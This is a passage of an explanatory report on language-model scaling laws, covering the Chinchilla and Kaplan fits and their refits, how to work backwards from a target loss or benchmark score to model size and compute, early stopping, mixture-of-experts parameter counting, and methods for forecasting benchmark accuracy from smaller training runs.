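# Scaling curves from parameter count to benchmark performance, and how far developers can choose a point on them

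## What a scaling curve is and what choosing a point on it would mean

A scaling curve relates a language model's performance to its size, the amount of text it is trained on, and the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers obtain one by training a series of models of increasing size, measuring the performance of each, and fitting a formula to the results. Developers mainly use this formula, called a scaling law, to predict a model's performance before paying to train it. The largest training runs cost about $500 million in computing alone, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

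### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a very large calculation whose behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training. Model size is the number of parameters, usually written N. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Its successor, K3.1 Pro, has more parameters than any other open-source model in the world, as People's Daily reported in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

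Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and D is the number of tokens a model trains on. Training compute, C, is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) in the run. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters. Each token takes about six operations per parameter: two in the forward pass, which makes the prediction, and four in the backward pass, which calculates how to correct it. This holds for a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token. Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only part of the network, so N must count only the parameters active for each token.

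Parameter count alone therefore determines very little. Among the models in the textbook's list, Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, Chinchilla has 70 billion and trained on 1.4 trillion, and the smallest Llama 3 has 8 billion and trained on 15 trillion. At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, their training runs took roughly 5.0, 5.9 and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The smallest model used the most compute, though Gopher is 35 times its size. Plotting performance against parameters gives a different curve from plotting it against compute, and "bigger models do better" is a safe rule only among models that share a training recipe.

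### Loss, and what comes after it

Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage. The model works through an enormous body of text and code and learns to predict the next token. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text held out of training. For each position, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the natural logarithm, and flip the sign. The loss is the average of these values, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. With only three tokens:

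- Probabilities given to the true next tokens: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8.
- Loss = (0.693 + 1.386 + 2.079) / 3 = 1.386, so perplexity = e^1.386 = 4.

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. The loss cannot reach zero because nobody can predict real text perfectly, and OpenAI, which published its own loss figures in November 2026, says it does not know the lowest achievable value. Both numbers also depend on the test text and on how the model splits text into tokens. Dividing by bytes of text instead of tokens, which gives "bits per byte", removes the dependence on how the text is split but not on which text is used.

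A model that has only been pretrained continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is everything a developer does to the model afterwards, mainly fine-tuning (more training on smaller, chosen sets of examples) and reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that people or an automatic checker judge to be good). Developers then report the model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, such as the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The score is normally the share of tasks the model gets right.

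A model's benchmark score depends on the test conditions, such as how many attempts it gets and how long it may reason before answering. These conditions now matter a good deal. Bengio and colleagues write that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. Much of this improvement does not show up in pretraining loss. OpenAI notes, for example, that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, drastically raises capability without changing perplexity. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore score very differently on a benchmark.

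### Two links, one smoother than the other

Predicting a benchmark score from a training plan usually takes two steps. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes the common version, in which developers predict loss from the numbers of parameters and training tokens, then predict accuracy from that loss.

In the first link, loss falls along a smooth power-law curve, with each doubling of model size or data lowering it by only a few percent. Marin, an open project that trains language models, built a series named Delphi to test how far such a curve holds, and recorded its forecast for the largest run in advance. That run trained a model of 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using about 10²³ FLOP. According to Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the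 final loss.

The same 25-billion-parameter model shows what can go wrong with the second link. It scored 25.9% on GSM8K. When van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, fitted an ordinary scaling law to the GSM8K scores of the smallest Delphi models, the forecast fell 13 percentage points short. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the target, only brought the miss down to 12. So a forecast of loss was off by a five-hundredth of the quantity in question, and a forecast of accuracy by half of it. (Their own method, which gives the small models hints so that they score above zero, came within 3 points.)

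Loss is easier to extrapolate than benchmark scores because it is an average over a great many tokens, each contributing a graded amount, so a slightly better model gets a slightly lower loss. A benchmark has far fewer items, and most are scored as right or wrong. On hard benchmarks, small models get nearly everything wrong, so their scores stay near zero and show no trend to extrapolate, even though the models may be improving. The problem is worse for tasks with many steps. If a task takes ten independent steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole task about 11% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it about 60% of the time. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like a sudden gain on the task.

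Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict than loss because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces this effect step by step through five model families and twelve benchmarks. Suppose a larger model gives the right answer a probability of 20%, up from 10%, so its loss on that answer falls. If the probability of one wrong answer rises from 5% to 25%, the larger model gets wrong a question that the smaller one got right. On ARC Challenge, a science benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share dropped to about 40% when the correct answer was compared only with the other options, and converting the result to right-or-wrong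 accuracy weakened the relationship further.

The second link, from loss to benchmark score, is still useful. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) ran small controlled experiments with models from 14 million to 600 million parameters, and each task's results fell on a single curve against loss, whichever training strategy produced the model. *ArchSpace* (2026) trained billion-parameter models under various settings. Every run finished within 1% of the lowest loss, but the run with the lowest loss did not have the highest benchmark score. Loss can therefore be a good guide to ranking models over a wide range but a poor one for choosing the best among models with nearly equal loss, which is a problem for developers who want to reach a precise benchmark level.

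The shape of the second curve is also partly an assumption. Forecasters commonly use an S-curve that rises from chance to a ceiling, and they assume that average loss alone is enough to predict accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises the S-curve as too rigid. Others skip loss and fit accuracy directly to compute, which extrapolated better than the two-step method in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025).

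### Three acts that go by one name

"Choosing a point on the curve" can describe at least three things a developer might do, and they require different evidence.

A developer can choose a target level, a level of performance fixed in advance, and then set the model's size and training compute so that the finished model performs at that level. Scaling curves are ordinarily used to predict performance from compute, but here the developer has to work out the compute from the performance. For loss, this is straightforward in principle, though many combinations of parameters and data give the same loss and the developer still has to pick one. For a benchmark score, it can be impossible. The unhinted GSM8K scores of the Delphi models stay at the noise floor until about 10²² FLOP, across a more than thousandfold range of compute, so a near-zero score could correspond to any budget in that range.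 Beyond that range, a developer who relied on the ordinary scaling law to get a model that scores about 13% would have built one that scores 26%.

Choosing a model's capabilities also requires more than predicting them. Schaeffer and colleagues quote OpenAI's remark, from its GPT-4 work, that a sense of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about safety and deployment. That is a reason to want a forecast, but it doesn't establish that a developer can choose a particular set of capabilities. OpenAI acknowledged in a November 2026 essay that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity.

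A developer can also set a cap by training a model, or building successors, until some measurement reaches an agreed level, then stopping. It needs only a rough forecast, or none, if it measures often enough. The measure must be possible to check, including by outsiders if several companies are to observe the same limit. OpenAI has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, but acknowledges the difficulty that developers test on different text and train on different mixtures of data.

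It also matters when loss is measured. In *ArchSpace*, runs with a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step) had lower loss for much of training, but a run with a higher rate finished with the lowest loss, after the final phase in which the rate is reduced. A measurement halfway through training therefore doesn't establish the finished model's loss, and one at the end of pretraining doesn't include what post-training will add. A cap on loss is therefore separate from a cap on what the model can do, even if it is meant to stand in for one.

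The third possibility is for the developer to test several models it has already trained, then pick which to release and at what setting. This requires no prediction, because the developer can measure each model directly. But it can only pick from the models it has, so they need to be close together in performance. Alibaba's Qwen family is a good example of a wide selection. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* found a very good Qwen model at basically every size up to 235 billion parameters. Four that it lists, with 4, 32, 80 and 235 billion parameters, score 43, 52, 54 and 57 on the Intelligence Index, a composite from the evaluator Artificial Analysis. With those four alone, a developer that wanted a score of 47 would have no model to match. They also came out at different times in 2025, so they are not points on one clean curve.

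Settings can fill some of the gaps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a single system that answers some requests quickly and thinks longer about others, with a "pro" version that reasons at greater length for those who pay for it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can decide which of these a customer gets. It gives up that control if it publishes the weights (the model's parameters), because anyone can then run and adapt the model. A company that releases a weaker model may also still use a stronger one internally, whereas a cap on development would prevent the stronger one from being trained.

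Scaling laws were made to predict performance from resources. The question here is how far a developer can work in reverse, by choosing a level of performance and then training, stopping at or releasing a model that is neither well below nor well above it. This question needs separate answers for loss and benchmark scores, for broad averages and single abilities, and for models before and after post-training. It also matters whether the developer has to convince only itself, or someone else too, that the model is at the chosen level.

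## From parameters and data to loss: the fitted laws and how to invert them

### Two laws that disagreed

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured how error falls as training data grow in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into subsets, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best model at each size. The error followed a power law, so multiplying the data by a fixed factor multiplied the error by a fixed factor. The exponents ran from −0.07 to −0.35, much shallower than the −0.5 or −1 that theory predicted. At −0.07, doubling the data lowers the error by about 5%. Better architectures moved the whole curve down without making it steeper. The power law did not hold with very little data, where the models did hardly better than guessing,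 and the team expected the error to flatten out at a floor with enough data.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) did the same for language models, with parameters and compute as well as data. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, excluding the embeddings (the table that turns each token into numbers), and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Loss fell as a power law in each quantity as long as the others were plentiful. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by 5%. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer one.

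They then asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text. The best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, so most of any new compute should go into parameters. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as many tokens. Over the next two years, many developers built very large models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

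Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) got a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They analysed the runs in three ways. First they picked out the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and found the size with the lowest loss. Finally they fitted one formula to all the losses. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for the growth of the best model size with compute, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. A model with the lowest loss for its training compute is called compute-optimal.

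They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

Why did the two groups disagree? Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the schedule for lowering the learning rate as training goes on. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation and found that it accounts for very little. They reproduced Kaplan's original setup, got an exponent of 0.86, and then changed one thing at a time:

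- Counting the compute of the network's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, brought the exponent to 0.70.
- Shortening the warmup, the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises, brought it to 0.60. The old warmup was so long that small models had to train past their best stopping point to get through it.
- Matching the schedule to each run's length, as Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, moved it only to 0.57.
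- Tuning the batch size and other optimiser settings for each model size brought it to 0.52, or 0.50 on a second dataset. This last step used no learning-rate decay at all.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the discrepancy to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but they are half of the total at around 20 million parameters. Pearce and Song took Chinchilla's formula, left out the embeddings, restricted it to Kaplan's small models, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. Five tiny models they trained themselves gave 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without. The two explanations differ on how much the training settings contributed, but both support Chinchilla's allocation. They also show a risk of extrapolating from small models, because a counting choice that makes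 no difference at 70 billion parameters skewed Kaplan's extrapolation.

### The law, term by term

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in their third analysis is the one most people mean by "the Chinchilla law":

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In the fitted law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. The published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Together with C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOPs, they give the loss and training compute for any combination of N and D.

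Take the sizes and token counts of the smallest Llama 3 model and of Chinchilla:

- 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens: 1.69 + 0.175 + 0.084 = 1.95.
- 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

The law predicts nearly the same loss for the two models at similar compute, although one is almost nine times the size of the other. Limited parameters add more to the small model's predicted loss, and limited data adds more to the large model's. The comparison is hypothetical because Meta and DeepMind trained the real models on different text with different tokenisers.

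It also depends on coefficients that have not held up very well. Hoffmann and colleagues did not release their data, so Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and refitted the formula:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They traced the difference to two mistakes. The original paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also stopped before it reached the best fit, as the original team confirmed. One symptom was a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on model size, a precision that would have required some 600,000 training runs. Another was that the published coefficients imply about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla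 on 20 per parameter. The refit gives about 20, which agrees with the first two analyses.

That ratio seems robust. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper can be interpreted in three ways that differ by up to 15.2%, and that the best ratio stays near 20 under each.

The predicted losses depend more on which fit is used. The refitted coefficients give a loss of 2.02 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.97 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Under the published coefficients, the small model could match the large one by training on about 26 trillion tokens, but under the refitted ones no amount of data would be enough, because having only 8 billion parameters keeps its loss above 1.99.

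### Why developers train small models on so much text

As van Duijn and colleagues stress, 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers also pay to run the model after training, and the cost of processing each token grows with the number of parameters. Meta trained its smallest models on about 143 tokens per parameter in the first Llama generation, 286 in the second and 1,875 in the third. Researchers call such models over-trained, although their loss is still falling when training ends.

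The refitted law makes the trade-off concrete. It gives the same loss of 2.02 for all of these:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| 34 billion | 640 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 70 billion | 360 billion | 1.5 × 10²³ |

The middle row is the compute-optimal model. The 8-billion-parameter model takes about 5.5 times as much compute to train, but less than a quarter as much to process each token. At two operations per parameter per token, these savings equal the extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens of use. A popular model can easily process more than that. The recipe for the Delphi models aims at compute-optimal training, but Marin Community's *About Delphi* (2026) likewise advises that a smaller, over-trained model may be the better choice for heavy use.

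A developer who wants a particular loss can choose N based on the cost of serving the model, then adjust the amount of training text to reach that loss. The model's size still limits how low the loss can go.

### Working backwards from a target loss

Suppose first that data are unlimited, so that the last term of the law disappears. Solving for the number of parameters gives

N = (A / (L − E))^(1/α)

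L − E is the reducible loss, the part that a better model could remove. With α = 0.34, N is proportional to (L − E)^(−2.94). Cutting the reducible loss by 10% therefore takes 0.9^(−2.94) = 1.36 times as many parameters, and halving it takes 7.7 times as many.

With a fixed amount of data, some loss targets are unreachable at any model size. On the refit, training on 1.4 trillion tokens leaves a data term of 0.075, so the loss stays above 1.89. If the developer can increase both parameters and data, one combination reaches each target with the least compute, and it satisfies α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β. Pearce and Song show that the reducible loss at these combinations is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α + β)), where C is compute and the exponent is about −0.18 on the refit. Cutting the reducible loss by 10% then takes about 80% more compute.

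Here is what the two sets of coefficients imply for a target loss of 1.90:

| | Published coefficients | Refitted coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss at the target | 0.21 | 0.083 |
| Parameters needed, data unlimited | 4.6 billion | 67 billion |
| Cheapest combination | 48 billion parameters, 4.9 trillion tokens | 460 billion parameters, 7.7 trillion tokens |
| Training compute | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

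Both columns describe the same experiment, but their compute figures differ by a factor of fifteen. Much of the difference comes from the loss floor, E. It can only be estimated from the fit, and the formula for N divides by L − E. When the target loss is close to the floor, a small error in E therefore causes a large relative error in L − E. In the refit, raising E by 0.01 increases the parameters needed for a loss of 1.90 by 45%. For a loss of 2.20, which is far above the floor, the increase is only 8%.

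Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of E at 0.03. Lowering or raising E by that much, with everything else held fixed, changes the parameter count needed for a loss of 1.90 to about 27 billion or about 240 billion. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because a fit with a different E would also have a different A and α to compensate.

A small error in loss becomes a large error in compute, though, because loss changes slowly with compute. Near a loss of 2.0 on the refitted law, each 1% of loss corresponds to about 60% of compute. Even a forecast within 0.2% of the final loss, like the one Marin made for its largest Delphi run, would leave the compute uncertain by about 12%.

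If the refit is right, a developer who relied on the published coefficients and trained a 48-billion-parameter model on 4.9 trillion tokens to reach a loss of 1.90 would end up at 1.96. The developer would have underestimated the compute needed to reach 1.90 by a factor of 15, but missed the target loss by only 3%. That 3% is a difference of 0.06, slightly more than the refitted gap between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models above. How much it changes what the model can do depends on how benchmark scores vary with loss.

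### How far a fitted law reaches

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, give good reason to doubt that the Chinchilla mistakes were a one-off and that careful fitting would produce a reliable curve. They took four published series of training runs, including the Delphi models, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to each with the standard procedure. Then they searched for other coefficients that matched the same runs at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the compute of each series' largest run. Between the highest and lowest curves, the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the series.

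Part of that spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard procedure missed the best possible fit by between 2% and 180%. But better optimisation wouldn't eliminate the spread. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits, both provably within 1% of the best one, whose compute estimates differed 75-fold. Several different curves can pass almost exactly through the same small runs and then diverge at larger scales. Marin's forecast for Delphi was very accurate, which suggests that a good recipe and a sensible choice of curve can do much better than the worst case, but it doesn't show that the small runs were enough to rule out other curves.

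The formula itself may also be slightly wrong. It adds the parameter term and the data term as if their effects were independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that the two interact, so increasing both together lowers the loss by more than their separate effects would suggest. The Chinchilla formula was accurate to within 1% in the middle of the range they studied, but was off by several percent where size and data were badly out of balance, as in heavily over-trained models.

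Their remedy is one extra exponent, k, on the sum of the two terms:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. On runs that the team trained at Meta, the new form cut the error for models well beyond the fitted range from 5.2% to 0.7%. On another group's data, it cut the same extrapolation error only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.3%. The new formula is probably better, but it still shouldn't be trusted to extrapolate arbitrarily far.

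The worked example, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, is in the region where the old formula does badly. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which refits five published sets of runs, reports that the recovered Chinchilla runs stop at 318 billion tokens, and the example uses 47 times as many. Those runs also used each piece of text only once, so the law can't distinguish new text from repeated text, and a developer who has run out of new text can't safely count repeats as extra tokens.

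A fitted law also depends on the recipe used to produce it. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained 22 models of up to 2 billion parameters, with various widths and depths, and refitted the law on different selections of the results. The exponent for the best model size ranged from 0.46 to 0.80. Under one fitting method, leaving out the checkpoints from the first 120 billion tokens moved it from the bottom of that range to the top. Another method gave a narrower range, from 0.63 to 0.75.

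Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude one can safely extrapolate a fitted scaling law. Only 13 of the papers involved training any model above 2 billion parameters, and most of the papers that reported the number of data points fitted used fewer than 50.

A developer that keeps the same architecture, data mixture, tokeniser and training settings can use a fitted law to predict losses at scales between those of its own runs to within about 1%. It can also predict somewhat beyond those runs, with growing error, though Marin's result suggests that the range can sometimes extend to a factor of 300. A law fitted to another team's models is a rough guide at best, and its floor applies only to the text on which that team measured the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had already stated that their constants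 depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning.

### Stopping a run early

A developer can avoid much of this extrapolation by measuring the loss during training and stopping when it reaches the target. Loss falls almost continuously as a model trains on more text, so in principle the developer can stop at nearly any value between the starting loss and the final one.

Hoffmann and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve set in advance to fit the planned length of the run. Stopping such a run halfway leaves the learning rate too high, and the model ends with a higher loss than one whose schedule was set for that length. They found that the loss was clearly higher once the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

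McLeish and colleagues used a training setup that suits early stopping much better. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warmup and saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model, every 2 billion tokens. To turn a checkpoint into a finished model, they lowered the learning rate to zero while training it on additional tokens, equal to 10% of those it had already seen. This "cooldown" reduces the loss, so a measurement taken just before it overstates the finished model's loss. The cooldown happens on a copy, so the main run can continue.

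A developer with a target loss could work as follows:

1. Train at a constant rate, saving checkpoints often.
2. Cool down a few early checkpoints to learn how much the loss drops in the cooldown.
3. Continue until the current loss minus that expected drop is close to the target, then cool down a copy.
4. If the result overshoots, go back to an earlier checkpoint and try again. If it falls short, go on training.

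Each attempt takes about a tenth of the compute spent up to that checkpoint. The developer can adjust the final loss in very small steps. At 100 billion tokens, the refitted law predicts that another 2 billion tokens lower it by about 0.0014, less than a tenth of a percent. Kaplan and colleagues found that the early part of a training curve roughly predicts the rest, so the developer can estimate in advance when the model will reach the target.

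Early stopping can't take the loss below what the model's size allows, so the developer has to start with a large enough model. If the model is much too large, training stops far short of 20 tokens per parameter, and the model is expensive to run for the loss it reaches. Early stopping also sets only the pretraining loss, and anyone with the checkpoint can resume training and lower it further.

### Counting parameters in a mixture of experts

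All the laws so far are for dense models. In a mixture of experts such as Kimi K3, parts of the network have many parallel versions, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. Memory use therefore depends on the total parameter count, and compute on the number of parameters active for each token.

Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters in total and 50 billion active ones, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total count in C ≈ 6ND would give 9 × 10²⁵, twenty times too much. Neither count gives the right loss in the refitted dense law, which predicts 1.94 for 50 billion parameters and 1.88 for 1 trillion. The extra experts lower the loss, so one would expect it to fall somewhere in between, but the dense law can't be used to work out where.

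A law for these models needs the number of experts as a separate variable. Clark and colleagues proposed one in 2022, which Li and colleagues give in their survey. Writing X for the number of experts and N for the size of the dense model to which they are added (roughly the active count), it is

log L = a log N + b log X + c log N log X + d

With one expert, log X is zero and the formula describes an ordinary dense model. Setting the two cases equal gives the dense model with the same loss:

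log N(dense) = log N + log X × (b + c log N) / a

The second term is the benefit of the experts. Clark and colleagues found that this benefit shrinks as N rises, so c has the opposite sign to a and b. A small mixture of experts performs like a much larger dense model, while a very large one performs more like a dense model of its active size. There is therefore no fixed conversion between total and active parameters.

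The estimate may be too pessimistic about large models. As Hoffmann and colleagues point out, Clark's team trained every model on the same number of tokens, which could hide some of the experts' benefit. The formula also has no term for data, so a developer can't use it to decide how long to train. To aim for a particular loss with a mixture of experts, the developer would have to train its own series of models, with the routing and the proportion of active parameters held fixed, and fit a new law to the results.

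## Forecasting a benchmark score from smaller models

A developer can use a loss law to estimate how well a planned model will predict text, but not what it will score on a benchmark. To forecast the score, researchers train a series of small models, called a training ladder, with the same recipe. They test each model on the benchmark and extend the trend to the planned model's size. Some researchers first predict the loss on the benchmark's answers, then predict accuracy from that loss. Others predict accuracy directly from training compute.

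### Two steps, through the task loss

For the first step, researchers usually replace the loss on general text with the task loss, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the benchmark's correct answers. A small model that picks the wrong answer nearly every time can still give the right one a little more probability than an even smaller model does, so the task loss shows a trend before accuracy does. The procedure is:

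1. Train the ladder and measure every model's task loss and accuracy.
2. Fit a power law from compute (or from parameters and tokens) to task loss.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, from task loss to accuracy.
4. Put the planned model's compute into the power law, then put the predicted loss into the sigmoid.

A common form of the sigmoid is

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the task loss, b is the accuracy from guessing, and a + b is the highest accuracy the curve allows. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between b and a + b. The steepness is set by k, which is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls.

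Suppose a four-option test has b = 0.25, a = 0.75, L₀ = 1 and k = −4. A predicted task loss of 0.80 gives a forecast of 76.7%. If the finished model's task loss is 0.85, the model scores 73.4%. The 6% error in the loss makes the forecast 3.3 percentage points too high, even with a perfect sigmoid.

In 2024, Meta forecast Llama 3's accuracy on multiple-choice tests in two steps, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple. Meta first related training compute to the log-probability of the correct choice, then used a sigmoid to convert that log-probability into accuracy.

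Developers often over-train the models they sell, so the method has to work for those too. Using a testbed of 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, researchers predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, about 640 per parameter, from runs that took 300 times less compute. They then linked perplexity to benchmark performance with a power law. In a later study, researchers fitted both steps to a ladder of small models in four sizes to predict the benchmark performance of two heavily over-trained models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion.

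The task loss is easy to define for multiple choice, but Krajewski and colleagues point out that it is less obvious what to measure when the model has to write a program or work out a number. Marin uses bits per byte for such tasks in its Delphi ladder, which forecasts scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of programming problems where the model's code must pass tests.

Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOP score near chance on the harder benchmarks, so they provide no rising curve to fit in the second step. Marin therefore fits the sigmoid on a pool of other models and applies it to its own. This works only if a given task loss corresponds to the same accuracy regardless of who trained the model, which may not hold because developers use quite different data.

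A single loss may also be too little information to predict a benchmark score. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) describes a law that relates the mixture of training data to loss, and loss to accuracy on 14 benchmarks. It fits all 14 with low error, but relating loss to accuracy requires losses on more than 200 validation sets.

### One step, straight to accuracy

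In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI reported forecasting the model's final loss and its performance on part of HumanEval from much smaller runs. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI fitted a power law to runs that used 1,000 times less compute. Aggregate performance followed the curve smoothly, though performance on individual problems sometimes fell as models grew.

OpenAI forecast the mean log pass rate there, which is different from the benchmark score. It is the logarithm of the share of attempts that succeed on each problem, averaged over the problems. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has an average pass rate of 50%, and so does a model that solves one 90% of the time and the other 10%, but their mean log pass rates are −0.69 and −1.20. A developer could therefore hit a target for the average pass rate and miss the corresponding target for the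 mean log pass rate.

The Apple team forecasts the score itself. Its law, published in December 2025, is

−log Q = A / C^α

where C is training compute and Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Multiplying compute by a fixed factor divides −log Q by a fixed factor, so the score climbs towards 100% ever more slowly. With an illustrative α of 0.25, a model at 50% would reach 68% with ten times the compute, 80% with a hundred times, and 88% with a thousand times.

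To test the law, Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments, training models of up to 17.6 billion parameters on up to 357 billion tokens and scoring them on twelve benchmarks. For the main forecast, they kept to 20 tokens per parameter, left out any run that scored within 5 points of chance, and fitted the law to runs that used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. They then predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. For comparison, they did the same with a more flexible six-parameter curve that allows one bend.

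| Benchmark | Task | Average miss of the direct law (points) | Average miss of the six-parameter curve (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder science questions | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| LAMBADA | Guessing a passage's last word | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 5.6 | 8.1 |
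| All twelve | | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Each curve did better on six of the twelve benchmarks. The direct law did better on average largely because it avoided the other curve's largest errors. It is therefore a sensible default, but a developer who cares about a particular benchmark can't assume it is the better choice.

The direct law did clearly better than the two-step method. Its forecasts in this comparison missed by an average of 1.5 points, while the two-step forecasts missed by 4.4 points with a straight line in the second step and 4.7 with a sigmoid. On ARC Challenge, the two-step sigmoid fitted the small runs better than the six-parameter curve but extrapolated worse. The Apple team attributes the two-step method's larger misses to errors in the first step that grow in the second.

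That is probably only part of the explanation. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues at New York University gave ordinary sigmoid laws the true loss of each future checkpoint, so the first step had no error. Their predictions were still off by 3.56 points on average across 66 tasks. The tasks and models differ from Apple's, so one can't subtract one figure from the other, but predicting accuracy from loss evidently causes a large error by itself.

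The two-step method still has the advantage that it can use models that score at chance, at least in its first step, while the direct law must exclude them. Krajewski and colleagues found that each benchmark has its own compute threshold, below which the fitted curves become unreliable. They also extrapolated much less far than the Delphi and GPT-4 forecasts, which extrapolated by factors of 300 and 1,000, so the 2-point average doesn't indicate how accurate a forecast that far out would be.

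The Apple team extended its law in two directions. One version replaces compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens, in the manner of the Chinchilla law:

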